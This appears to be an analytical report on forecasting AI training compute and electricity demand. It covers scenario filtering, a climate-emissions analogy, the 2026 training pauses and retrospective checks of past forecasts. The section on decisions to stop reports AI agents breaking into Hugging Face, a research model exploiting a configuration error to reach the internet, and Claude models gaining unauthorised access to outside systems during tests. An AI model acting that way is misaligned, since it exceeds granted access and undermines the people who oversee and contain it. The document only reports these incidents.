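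A similar bias arises when forecasters adjust their inputs until the results look reasonable. Suppose a model of AI's power demand has two mistakes, one that doubles the result and one that halves it, so it gives the correct answer of 20 GW. A forecaster who expected 10 GW looks for an error, finds the one that doubles the result, and fixes it. The model now gives the expected 10 GW, so the forecaster stops looking, even though fixing the mistake has made the forecast half what it should be.

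Several checks can also rest on one input, such as Epoch AI's estimate of growth in chip production, which RAND and CSIS both reuse. Suppose outcomes above 16 GW fail three checks, and a forecaster halves their weight for each failure. If the checks are independent, the weight falls to one-eighth and the chance of a run above 16 GW falls from 15.9% to 2.3%. If all three depend on the same figure for chip production, they amount to one check, so the forecaster should halve the weight only once, which lowers the chance to 8.6%.

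Many ceilings are themselves forecasts, with ranges as wide as those of the scenarios they are meant to limit. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of the power one developer could obtain across several sites ran from 2 to 45 GW. If the ceiling in the invented example is also uncertain by a factor of two around 16 GW, and is independent of what developers want, a run still has an 8% chance of exceeding 16 GW, and the 95th percentile is about 18 GW. The chance is higher if the same boom raises both demand and supply.

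Readers may then treat the remaining range as a probability interval. In the example, the middle 90% after the hard filter runs from 2.4 to 14.3 GW. If the ceiling does not exist, that range contains the outcome only 76% of the time (0.9 × 84.1%), so it misses 24% of the time rather than the 10% readers would expect.

### What an unfiltered forecast gets wrong

Without filtering, most of the data used in AI forecasts would bias them upwards. Companies announce data centres to attract investors, customers and suppliers, and have little reason to publicise the ones they abandon. Developers also ask several utilities for the power to run a single site. The queue of power requests in Texas, at about 474 GW, is nearly four times the capacity of all the data centres in the world today. A forecaster who refused to discount that queue for fear of introducing bias would publish a figure that nobody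 in the industry believes.

Extrapolated trends need limits too, and the error grows with the horizon. In EPRI's median path, the power needed for the largest training run grows by a factor of 2.6 a year from about 80 MW at the start of 2025. At that rate, a single run would need 240 GW during 2033, as much as the IEA expects all the world's data centres combined to have in 2030. Extrapolating a faster trend can give implausible results sooner. Training compute for notable language models grew by a factor of 9.5 a year between 2017 and 2024. Extended for five years from Grok 4, that rate gives almost 4 × 10^31 FLOP in mid-2030, nearly eight times the top of Epoch AI's 2024 range for what chip supply could support.

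Exponential growth also gives the fastest scenarios a large influence on averages. In the invented forecast, the median is 8 GW but the mean is 10.2 GW. Outcomes above 16 GW have a 16% probability but contribute 38% of the mean. If a developer can get at most 16 GW, the correct mean is 8.9 GW, and an analyst who does not apply the limit overstates expected demand by about 15%. If a utility built plants to meet the overstated demand, customers would pay for the excess capacity.

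However, a hard ceiling corrects inflated inputs poorly. Suppose the invented forecast is right, but announcements have inflated a second forecaster's figures by half, so that the median is 12 GW instead of 8. If this forecaster drops everything above 16 GW, the median falls to 8.9 GW, close to the correct value, but the 95th percentile falls to 15 GW, when it should be 25. Multiplying every figure by two-thirds, the share of announced capacity that gets built in this example, would correct both the median and the upper end. Completion rates like ERCOT's make this kind of correction.

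### What happened in climate research

Climate researchers have publicly argued over the same choice. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, uses databases of more than a thousand scenarios for future emissions. Its 2021 report assigns no likelihoods to the scenarios it assesses, but it also describes the likelihood of the highest-emission ones as low.

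Pielke, Burgess and Ritchie (2022), in *Plausible 2005–2050 emissions scenarios project between 2 °C and 3 °C*, applied a hard filter to 1,164 emissions scenarios. They adopted Wiek and colleagues' definition of plausibility and reasoned that a scenario that has already diverged from reality can no longer occur. They therefore compared each scenario's growth in carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry with a benchmark. The benchmark was observed emissions from 2005 to 2020, then the IEA's Stated Policies Scenario to 2050. A scenario passed if its average growth rate stayed within 0.3 percentage points a year of the benchmark, or 0.1 in a stricter version.

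Only 104 scenarios passed the looser test and 35 the stricter one. All the survivors project between 2 and 3 °C of warming by 2100, with a median of 2.2 °C. The well-known scenarios with 4 to 5 °C of warming failed. The researchers found that changing the tolerance made little difference to this range, but that changing the benchmark made a large one:

| Benchmark for growth in emissions | Highest yearly emissions in 2100 among survivors | Survivors outside 2 to 3 °C |
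|---|---|---|
| Observations, 2005–2019 | about 70 to 100 billion tonnes | a few above 3 °C |
| Observations, 2005–2020 | about 60 to 80 billion tonnes | a few above 3 °C |
| Observations, then the IEA's stated policies to 2050 | just under 40 billion tonnes | none |
| Observations, then the IEA's announced pledges to 2050 | about 20 billion tonnes | some between 1.5 and 2 °C |

The exclusion of warming above 3 °C therefore depends on one IEA projection, as Pielke and colleagues acknowledge. *Most plausible 2005-2040 emissions scenarios project less than 2.5 degrees C* (Pielke and Burgess, 2021), an earlier version of the analysis, used IEA projections only to 2040. Its median was also 2.2 °C, but only 71% of its surviving scenarios fell between 2 and 3 °C. In the later analysis all of them did, probably because it used a newer IEA outlook and extended the benchmark by ten years.

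The filter also tested high and low scenarios differently. Many of the scenarios that passed remove large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air after 2050, using technology that doesn't yet exist at scale, and the researchers didn't assess whether this is feasible. In the median scenario that passed, burning fossil fuels still emits about 10 billion tonnes a year in 2100, and carbon removal brings net emissions to zero. So a high scenario could fail for growing slightly too fast before 2050, while a low one could pass by relying heavily on later carbon removal whose feasibility was never assessed.

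Other researchers disagreed about what a scenario should have to match. In a 2020 exchange cited by Pielke and colleagues, Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy argued that the highest-emission pathway tracked cumulative emissions, while Hausfather and Peters called it a problematic scenario for near-term emissions. These positions are compatible, because a pathway can match total emissions so far but have the wrong growth rate. Hausfather and Peters also proposed a milder remedy than deleting the highest scenarios, asking that they be "clearly labelled as unlikely worst cases" (quoted in Reason, an American magazine). A labelled scenario remains available to people who have to plan for unlikely outcomes, such as sea wall designers.

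The strongest argument for the filter is that the unfiltered set was biased. Every baseline scenario, the type researchers often use as "business as usual", projected faster growth in emissions to 2050 than the benchmark did, and all but one exceeded it by at least 0.3 percentage points a year. Policies designed around such baselines assume more carbon removal than the world may need. The baselines' faster growth is good evidence that using the unfiltered scenarios would also have misled people, although part of the benchmark is a projection that could be too low. The IEA had been revising that projection downwards for several years.

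When forecasters filter AI scenarios, the choice of benchmark can matter more than the strictness of the test. A forecaster who kept only scenarios close to the IEA's outlook for data centres would also be assuming, as the IEA does, that investment growth slows to about 12% a year. A scenario can also match the number of AI chips sold so far and still be wrong about how fast sales are growing, which parallels the exchange over cumulative emissions. Pielke and colleagues expect the set of plausible scenarios to shrink as events rule some out, and they want scenarios updated much more often. The need for frequent updates is greater for AI, where the outlook changes more in a year than the outlook for emissions does in a decade.

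The tight tolerances used for emissions scenarios don't work for training compute. A gap of 0.3 percentage points in annual growth compounds to about 14% over the 45 years of the emissions benchmark. For training compute, growth rates of 3.6 and 4.2 times a year, both within Epoch AI's range for the past trend, produce results that differ by a factor of 2.2 after only five years. World emissions also change slowly because they reflect the decisions of billions of people, whereas a few companies decide the size of the largest training run, and any of them can change its plans within a week.

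### Decisions to stop

Resource filters test whether developers could train a model of a given size. They don't account for the possibility that a developer with enough chips, power and money might decide to wait, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in 2026.

| Developer | What it stopped | For how long | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks in summer | Ended |
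| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Restarted |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days in September | Ended 1 October |
| Anthropic | Reinforcement learning in higher-risk environments | Several weeks in summer | Mostly ended by 31 August |
| Anthropic | Initial training of its next model | At least six weeks, November to January | In force in early December |

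In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company then stopped some training to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring, at "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI held back its largest planned run while it tested safeguards on smaller ones. That run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *path to astra*. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that training resumed on 1 October.

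After finding that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic paused reinforcement learning in higher-risk environments while it built a monitor for them, the company reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Some environments were still waiting for review at the end of August. Anthropic later put off initial training of its next model, this time without a preceding incident. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that the delay was meant to improve the company's security and alignment, as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

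Outsiders can't fully verify the delay. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter article, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. But it notes that Anthropic's prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and that a false statement there would carry legal risk. The delay is therefore probably real, but outsiders have only Anthropic's word for its exact length.

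Pauses this short hardly affect a forecast for 2030. If training compute grows fivefold a year, delaying the whole path by six weeks makes the largest run on any given date about 17% smaller, and an 11-day delay makes it 5% smaller. The true effect may be smaller, because the developer keeps receiving chips during the pause and can start a larger run afterwards. Total energy use changes even less. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic's smaller-scale research is continuing, and both companies still have users to serve.

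Safeguards can use computing capacity even when they don't pause training. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. With a fixed number of chips, a developer with that overhead could do about 17% less of the monitored work, and if training had been paused, the loss would continue after it resumed.

A long stop would matter much more. The invented forecast could also include a 10% chance that a law or an agreement between companies halts growth in the largest run for two years. At EPRI's median rate, losing two years of growth divides power by 2.6², so the median if growth halts is about 1.2 GW. Including this chance lowers the overall median only from 8 to 7.3 GW and leaves the 95th percentile near 24 GW, but it lowers the 5th percentile from 2.6 to 1.1 GW. A forecaster who checked only chips and electricity would have missed this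 possibility.

The 2026 pauses are weak evidence for a stop of that length. They lasted days or weeks, and the companies ended most of them once they had fixed specific problems. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Amodei calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wants the industry to slow down. But the pauses do show that developers sometimes leave capacity unused for reasons other than cost, so a forecast that gives such decisions zero probability is too confident about its lower end.

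### What a missing slow scenario would hide

People often want compute forecasts so they can predict how capable AI will be. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures capability by time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a system can complete at a given success rate, based on how long they would take a skilled person. The horizon at 50% success doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) asked how slower compute growth would affect this trend. Becker works at METR.

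In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. Developers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also takes compute, and new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. After a short adjustment, algorithmic efficiency then grows in proportion to growth in experimental compute. Both time horizons and compute had grown exponentially at steady rates. From this the researchers derive that

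growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of research compute

where research compute covers both training and experiments, and both growth rates are logarithmic. Halving the growth rate therefore means going from, say, 4 times a year to 2 times. The horizon would then double every 14 months instead of every seven.

The constant c equals γ × (1 + r), where γ is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more training compute with the same algorithms, and r is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency that eventually follows from 1% more experimental compute. The paper estimates γ at 0.454 and r at 0.95, which makes c about 0.89. This fits OpenAI's record, in which the two growth rates had been nearly equal.

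The researchers tested the assumption that γ stays constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share the same algorithms. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizon within each group of results, and 95% after the researchers adjusted for some models' inefficient mix of size and training data. The largest models fell slightly below the line. The researchers don't regard this test as decisive because it covered only two families.

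They then used OpenAI's spending projections, as reported in September 2025. Under these projections, compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and much more slowly afterwards. Systems that complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, as the old trend implies. Systems that complete them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the trend implies.

The delay is longest for the most distant milestones because more of the progress towards them happens at the slower rate. If growth falls to a third of its earlier rate, a milestone that was one year away when the slowdown began arrives two years late, and one that was two years away arrives four years late. Diminishing returns would lengthen the delays further. When the researchers let γ fall as compute rises, which slight evidence from the largest models suggests it might, the delay for week-long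 tasks grew from two years to seven.

A forecaster could easily filter out this slow path because it doesn't match past growth and looks too pessimistic in a fast market. Yet it comes from a leading developer's plan and passes every resource check, since it needs fewer chips and less power than the trend. Someone who saw only the fast path would expect AI to complete month-long tasks by 2029, and might rush rules or safety research that could have had four more years. Dropping the slow path also hides from energy planners the risk of building power plants for demand that arrives late.

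The size of the delay depends on Whitfill and colleagues' assumption that experimental compute is the only input to better algorithms. That assumption may not hold, because AI systems might speed up AI research without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues show that including human researchers changes little, since halving compute growth would still cut time-horizon growth by about 45%, but AI systems doing research could change more. UNN reports a METR study from November 2026 in which Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI. If most of that gain comes from labour rather than compute, capabilities could keep advancing quickly through a compute slowdown, and the delays would be shorter. Slow compute growth would still be plausible, but forecasters could infer less from it about AI's abilities.

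### Whose losses set the threshold?

Whether a scenario is too unlikely to keep depends on what the user would lose by ignoring it. Let p be its probability, L the extra loss from being unprepared if it happens, and K the cost of preparing. If preparation prevents the whole loss, the scenario is worth keeping when

p × L > K

Suppose preparing a grid for a run above 16 GW costs $1 billion and being unprepared would cost $30 billion. The planner should then keep the scenario if its probability is above 3.3%, as it is after soft weighting (5.4%). If being unprepared would cost only $10 billion, the threshold rises to 10% and the planner can drop the scenario.

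Losses also determine how much damage a filter does. A planner who loses a dollars for each gigawatt of shortage and b dollars for each gigawatt of surplus minimises the expected loss by planning for the percentile a ÷ (a + b). Applied to the invented forecast, this gives:

| Cost of a gigawatt short, relative to a gigawatt of surplus | Percentile to plan for | Without a filter | After dropping everything above 16 GW |
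|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50th | 8.0 GW | 7.0 GW |
| 4 times | 80th | 14.3 GW | 10.9 GW |
| 19 times | 95th | 25.0 GW | 14.3 GW |

If the ceiling is wrong, the same filter makes one user misjudge capacity by 1 GW and another by almost 11 GW. A utility's customers, who would pay for idle plants, may prefer a strict filter. A government preparing for dangerous AI capabilities has more to lose from an unexpectedly large training run and should want a lenient filter. An institute that publishes a single forecast can't choose a cut-off that suits all of these users.

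### Which remedies work?

Publishing both the unfiltered and filtered results lets each user decide how far to trust the ceiling. In the invented example, a reader who sees 25 and 14.3 GW side by side knows that the upper end depends on a judgement about supply. Epoch AI's researchers published both sets of results for their investment scenarios. The drawback is that advocates can quote whichever number suits them, though they can do that with any range.

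Stating the ceilings in advance prevents a forecaster from adjusting inputs until the answer looks right. This works only if the forecaster also records the source of each ceiling, or two ceilings based on the same chip forecast will look like independent checks. Ceilings set in advance soon go out of date in AI. For example, Epoch AI's 2024 allowance of 30 GW for American AI in 2030 already looked too low by 2026. Forecasters should therefore be able to revise a ceiling when new evidence arrives, provided they publish the old result alongside the new one.

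Low scenarios deserve the same scrutiny as high ones, but need different questions. A forecaster can ask what the owners of existing chips would do with them, how long a decision to stop would have to last, and who would enforce it. Few projections in which AI uses less electricity in 2030 than in 2024 would remain plausible after these questions, but a two-year halt with a stated cause might. Adding a hard floor doesn't solve the problem. If the forecaster in the example also drops everything below 4 GW, the median returns to the correct 8 GW, but the middle 90% runs from 4.4 to 14.6 GW, compared with 2.6 to 25 GW originally, which is far too narrow.

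Reducing the weight of outcomes instead of dropping them avoids most of this bias, but forecasters have to choose the weights. Giving the outcomes above 16 GW a weight of 10% puts the 95th percentile at 15 GW, and a weight of 50% puts it at 20 GW. This 5 GW gap is wide, but smaller than the gap between dropping the outcomes and keeping them at full weight.

A forecaster can also replace the arbitrary weight with an estimate of how likely the ceiling is to be wrong. If there is a one-in-three chance that 16 GW is no real limit, the chance of a larger run is a third of the original 15.9%, or 5.3%, almost the same as with the 30% weight. Engineers and chip makers can judge whether a particular ceiling will hold, and their judgments can be checked later. For chip packaging in 2028, they might put the chance that the ceiling is wrong close to zero, in which case treating it as a hard limit would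 distort the forecast little. For power in 2030, they would probably put that chance much higher.

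## How accurate have earlier judgements been?

Forecasters have published claims about the growth of AI compute since 2018, and about computers' electricity use for much longer. Enough time has passed to compare many of these claims with what happened, and to check whether ruling out scenarios that seemed implausible would have improved the forecast or excluded the actual outcome.

### The 3.4-month doubling

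OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is more than tenfold growth a year. It had risen over 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, from October 2017. OpenAI thought the trend could last several more years and cautioned against being confident that it would slow in the short term. The largest runs used hardware costing less than $10 million, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware, so there was room to spend more.

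The trend was probably already ending. GPT-3, released in May 2020, used about 600,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, but only about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero. At the 2018 rate, record training compute would have grown about 550-fold between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3. The trend's last data point was also AlphaGo Zero, one of the two outlying Go programs, which made growth look faster than it was.

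A check on affordability would have caught the problem, and some people made one. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, argued within two months that experiments growing this fast would soon cost too much. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, worked out when. They were at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, and they priced the trendline at Google's cloud rates:

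| Comparison | Cost | When one training run would cost as much |
|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, a fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| Search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| A year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's GDP | $450 billion | October 2024 |
| Entire US economy | one year's GDP | June 2026 |

Cheaper computing hardly changed these dates. If the price of computing halved every two years, a training run would cost as much as US GDP in May 2027, 11 months later than if the price stayed constant. Limits on chip supply led to a similar date. By December 2025, training a single model would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years, and having ten times as many chips would delay this by only a year. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, and might have broken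 already.

They were right that the trend would break. Their trendline, extended to mid-2025, reaches about 5 × 10^29 FLOP, a thousand times the compute of Grok 4. Checking the trend against a resource ceiling clearly improved the forecast, and a rough ceiling was enough because the trend was so fast. When compute doubles every 3.4 months, a ceiling that is wrong by a factor of ten moves the predicted break by 11 months. At today's growth rate of 4.2 times a year, the same error moves it by 19 months, so forecasters now need more accurate ceilings.

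Lohn and Musser did worse on what would happen next. They expected progress to depend more on better algorithms and specialised applications than on scaling up, and recommended that governments focus on talent rather than on outspending rivals on computing power. But between GPT-3 and Grok 4, the compute used in the largest known training run grew about 1,600-fold, or by a factor of 4.3 a year. They also thought data traffic between processors was arguably the main obstacle to larger models. At the time, one of the largest models had been trained on 4,480 chips. Meta later trained Llama 3.1 on 16,000 much faster chips, and xAI's first Colossus site opened with the capacity of 100,000.

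Their own figures were consistent with this growth. They estimated that a model with 100 trillion parameters would need 83,000 chips for a year, only 0.2% of the chips they thought data centres bought annually. Their cost method started from an estimate of $1.65 million for GPT-3 and held prices constant. If compute grew 4.3 times a year, the same method would have a training run costing as much as US GDP in about 2031 instead of 2026. A forecaster who had tested several growth rates would have ruled out tenfold annual growth but not fourfold.

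CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* later noted, correctly, that compute for the largest models was growing more slowly than in the 2010s. It took this as a sign that demand for such models was slowing. But compute was still roughly quadrupling every year, and developers soon spent far more on it.

### What people would spend

To estimate when AI might transform the economy, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" compared the compute needed to train such AI with the compute developers could afford. She assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that spending would then double about every two years before slowing as it neared 1% of GDP. The $1 billion figure was bold, since GPT-3 had cost a few million dollars.

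Cotra's forecast turned out fairly close. If GPT-4 cost $40 million in March 2023 and costs then grew between 2.4 and 3.5 times a year, the largest run of mid-2025 cost roughly $300 million to $700 million. Her forecast was between 1.4 and 3.3 times that estimate. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, also judges that she came close on spending and on the price of computing.

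Skilled forecasters in a 2022 tournament did much worse, although they had two more years of evidence. Their median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, and the high end of their range was $70 million. GPT-4's training cost had probably passed the median before the tournament ended, and the same growth rates imply a true figure for 2024 of about $190 million to $380 million. Filtering scenarios by these forecasters' judgement would have excluded the one that occurred. ChatGPT had not yet been released, and a tenfold rise in spending presumably looked like an extreme claim that a careful forecaster should discount.

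Cotra's largest error was in her forecast of algorithmic efficiency, which no check on money or chips would have caught. According to Astral Codex Ten, she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the measured gain was about 200%. She had said that she spent less time on this input than on any other, and she based it mainly on one study of image-recognition models. Effective compute, which is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, grew 10.7 times a year, against her forecast of 3.6. Her forecast of compute itself was also somewhat low, partly because she left out the lengthening of training runs. It implied growth of about 2.8 times a year (3.6 divided by 1.3), and the measured rate was 3.6. Over five years, that gap compounds to a factor of about 3.5.

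### The slowdown after GPT-5

In 2024, one forecaster gave a 33% probability that growth in the number of chips used for leading training runs would slow significantly right after GPT-5, because there might not be enough power at a single site. GPT-4 had used 15 to 25 MW, and the forecaster expected GPT-5 to use perhaps ten times as many chips and 250 MW. Another tenfold increase would need a site of up to 2.5 GW, which might not exist until 2028.

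Nobody outside OpenAI can check this prediction, because the company hasn't disclosed how many chips trained GPT-5 or its successors. GPT-5's final training run probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's, so the argument was wrong to assume a great leap. The construction estimate looks good so far, since Microsoft's Fairwater site should need about 2.7 GW, including overheads, in 2028.

However, a 2.5 GW site in 2028 would fit the historical trend. Growing from 25 MW in 2022 to 2.5 GW in 2028 requires growth of 2.2 times a year, the historical rate EPRI reports for training clusters. The predicted slowdown came from assuming that GPT-5 would first jump ahead of the trend. A forecaster who ruled out scenarios above 2.5 GW would have been right about the power available in 2028, but could still have rejected the trend for no good reason.

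### Two formal tests

Well-known predictions are an unreliable measure of forecasters' accuracy because people remember the striking ones. A back-test avoids this bias by applying one method to old data and counting its errors.

Epoch AI tested its forecast of how many notable models would exceed various compute thresholds. It fitted the trend in training compute to data up to 2022, then predicted how many new models would pass each of four high thresholds in 2024. The predictions were off by an average of 5 models, or 8.5 when it used only data up to 2019, before GPT-3.

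These errors are hard to interpret without the counts behind them. Kumar and Manning list 54 models above 10^23 FLOP for 2023 but only 4 above 10^25. An error of 5 models would be small for the lower threshold but larger than the entire count for the higher one. The average also doesn't show whether the predictions were too high or too low. Both versions of the test end in 2024, after years of rapid growth, so they can't show how accurate the method would be if growth slowed.

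More importantly, the test left out the parts of the method that involve judgement. Epoch AI extrapolated training compute directly instead of deriving it from investment, price-performance and run length. It didn't test the three investment scenarios, or the comparison with total power that led the researchers to lower investment in the median and aggressive ones. The results therefore support extrapolating the trend, but give no evidence on whether the power comparison helps. Testing that would require writing investment scenarios using only what was known in 2019, comparing them with that year's power forecasts, and checking whether the comparison would have ruled out the growth that actually occurred by 2024. It would be hard to keep hindsight from influencing those scenarios.

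Kumar and Manning ran their model for 2020 to 2023 and compared its 90% intervals with the recorded counts:

| Models above | 2021: recorded | 2021: interval | 2023: recorded | 2023: interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 9 | 8 to 27 | 54 | 36 to 128 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 3 | 0 to 3 | 19 | 13 to 44 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 0 | 0 to 0 | 4 | 0 to 5 |

Every recorded count fell inside its interval, as did another 12 counts of models close to the frontier. Kumar and Manning call this considerable evidence that their intervals for 2025 to 2028 will hold. I think it is weak evidence, because they tested the model on years that were in the 2017 to 2023 data they had fitted it to. Four of the 24 comparisons were also trivial, with a count of zero and an interval from zero to zero. If the 90% intervals were well calibrated, about two of the other 20 counts should have fallen outside them. The comparisons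 overlap too much for this result to prove that the intervals are too wide, but it doesn't show that they are the right width either.

One result comes closer to a real test. Kumar and Manning's model, which was not fitted to data from 2024, estimated that 23 AI models were above 10^25 FLOP at the end of that year, with a range of 18 to 27. They cite a count of 24. But they had set the size of 2024's largest AI model to its recorded value, which removed one of the main uncertainties.

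### Forecasts that should be due for a verdict

Both groups published forecasts in spring 2025 for the number of models above 10^26 FLOP, when Kumar and Manning knew of two:

| Forecast | End of 2025 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, median scenario | 10 | 30 |
| Epoch AI, conservative to aggressive | | 10 to 80 |
| Kumar and Manning, median | 7 | 24 |
| Kumar and Manning, 90% interval | 3 to 11 | 12 to 38 |

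Neither forecast has been judged right or wrong because, as Epoch AI notes, data on closed frontier models have been limited since early 2025. Counting only models with published compute estimates would give too low a total, which could lead a forecaster to conclude wrongly that growth had stalled. Counting product launches would give too high a total. Epoch AI counts only new training runs. It treats DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model, for example, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further.

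Hardware figures can't settle the question, because both the conservative and the aggressive scenario were feasible. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 33,000 H100s for 100 days at 35% utilisation. Eighty such runs in one year would use about 6% of the 12 million or more H100 equivalents running at the end of 2025.

Part of Kumar and Manning's forecast also seems to rest on a misreading. They gave most weight to growth of 3.4 times a year, which they took to be Dean's forecast for all AI computing. In the version published with *AI 2027*, Dean expects the leading company's compute to grow 3.4 times a year and the world's 2.25 times, because the company's share of the total grows 1.5 times a year. Using 2.25 instead of 3.4 would have reduced their blended rate from 4.1 to about 3.3 and lowered all their counts. If their forecast turns out to be accurate, this error may have offset another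 one.

Dean's own forecast is easier to score, since estimates of chip sales don't depend on what developers disclose about their models.

| | Dean, April 2025 | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2024 | 8.5 million H100e | about 6.7 million |
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | 20 million sold, 12 to 16 million running |
| Growth of the stock in 2025 | 2.1 times | 3 times |
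| Growth of the leading company's compute | 3.4 times a year | about 4 times (OpenAI in 2025) |
| Power for AI data centres, 2025 | 15 GW | 13 to 18 GW |
| World stock, end of 2026 | 40 million H100e | about 53 million, if sales grow 2.5-fold |

The later estimates come from Epoch AI or follow from its figures. The forecast for the end of 2025 was good, partly because two errors offset each other. Dean started from a stock that was probably too high and expected it to grow too slowly. Offsetting errors also made his power forecast more accurate. Fewer chips were running than he expected, but at OpenAI's ratio of about 1,100 watts per H100e, each drew more than the 750 watts he assumed. The errors in the stock forecast offset each other over nine months, but may not over a longer period. If the sales trend has held, the stock will end 2026 about a third above his forecast.

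A stricter filter would have made Dean's forecast less accurate. He assumed that makers of chip packaging and memory would double capacity each year because they had recently grown even faster, although they planned to expand it only about 1.6-fold. If he had used their planned figure, his method would have given growth in the world's stock of about 1.8 times a year instead of 2.25, in a year when it tripled.

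Companies' spending plans were too low as well. For 2025, Dean listed announced plans of $100 billion from Amazon, $80 billion from Microsoft, $75 billion from Google and $65 billion from Meta, or $320 billion in all. These companies had spent about $250 billion in 2024, and Epoch AI reports that hyperscalers' capital spending rose about 70% in 2025, which implies roughly $425 billion. Some of the gap arises because Microsoft's figure was for a financial year that began in mid-2024. Still, a forecaster who treated these plans as a ceiling would have ruled out the spending that occurred that year.

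### The internet and the power grid

Energy forecasters have a longer record, and it includes a famous overestimate. In 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that the internet already used about 8% of American electricity, and that computers and networks could use half the grid's output within a decade. They assumed, among other things, that a typical PC and its peripherals needed about 1,000 watts.

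Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory replaced the assumptions behind the estimate of the internet's electricity use with measurements. They found that the estimate was about eight times too high and that the internet's share of American electricity was near 1%. All the country's office, telephone and network equipment together used about 3%. Koomey later estimated that data centres used around 2% of American electricity in 2010, although computing had been predicted to be approaching half by then.

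A simple consistency check would have ruled out the 1999 claim, because the internet can't use more electricity than all the equipment it runs on. The starting figure was impossible, so a hard filter was appropriate whatever the forecast assumed about future growth.

Growth then slowed while computing boomed. Eric Masanet, Koomey and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2020 that the world's data centres had used 194 TWh in 2010 and 205 TWh in 2018, a rise of 6%. Over the same period, the amount of computing they did rose 6.5-fold. Servers became more efficient, operators ran more work on each machine, and much of the work moved from small server rooms to large sites that waste less power on cooling. In yearly terms:

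growth in energy = growth in computing × change in energy per unit of computing ≈ 1.26 × 0.80 ≈ 1.01

Forecasts of data centres' electricity use have been wrong in both directions. By 2020, earlier predictions of explosive growth had proved wrong, so forecasters had good reason to distrust new ones. But in 2016, researchers at the Berkeley laboratory had projected that American data centres would use about 73 TWh in 2020, hardly more than in 2014, and this proved too low. In 2024, the laboratory estimated that annual use had reached 76 TWh by 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023. Worldwide use would have been about 215 TWh in 2025 if it had kept rising at its 2010–2018 rate, but the IEA's figures are 415 TWh for 2024 and 485 TWh for 2025.

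AI broke the pattern even though efficiency kept improving. OpenAI's power per H100e fell by about 27% in 2025, faster than the 20% a year of the calm period, but the world's stock of AI computing tripled. If other owners' chips improved as much as OpenAI's, the same formula implies that the power needed for AI grew by a factor of about 2.2 in a year (3 × 0.73).

If AI used about 62 TWh in 2024, it accounts for less than a third of the increase in data centre electricity use since 2018. Much of the rest must come from other computing and from differences in what Masanet's group and the IEA count. In the early years, AI's share was so small that its rapid growth barely showed in the total. Forecasters who tracked AI servers separately could have anticipated the break in the trend, which those who looked only at the total would have noticed late.

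Keeping only scenarios close to recent growth, as Pielke and colleagues did for emissions, would have excluded the growth that occurred. A check on resources would have kept it, since the power industry could easily supply another 200 TWh over six years. Masanet's group claimed only that the next doubling of computing could come with almost no extra electricity if efficiency kept improving, and they asked for better data on what AI would need. Planners who took this as a forecast of flat demand extended it well beyond one doubling.
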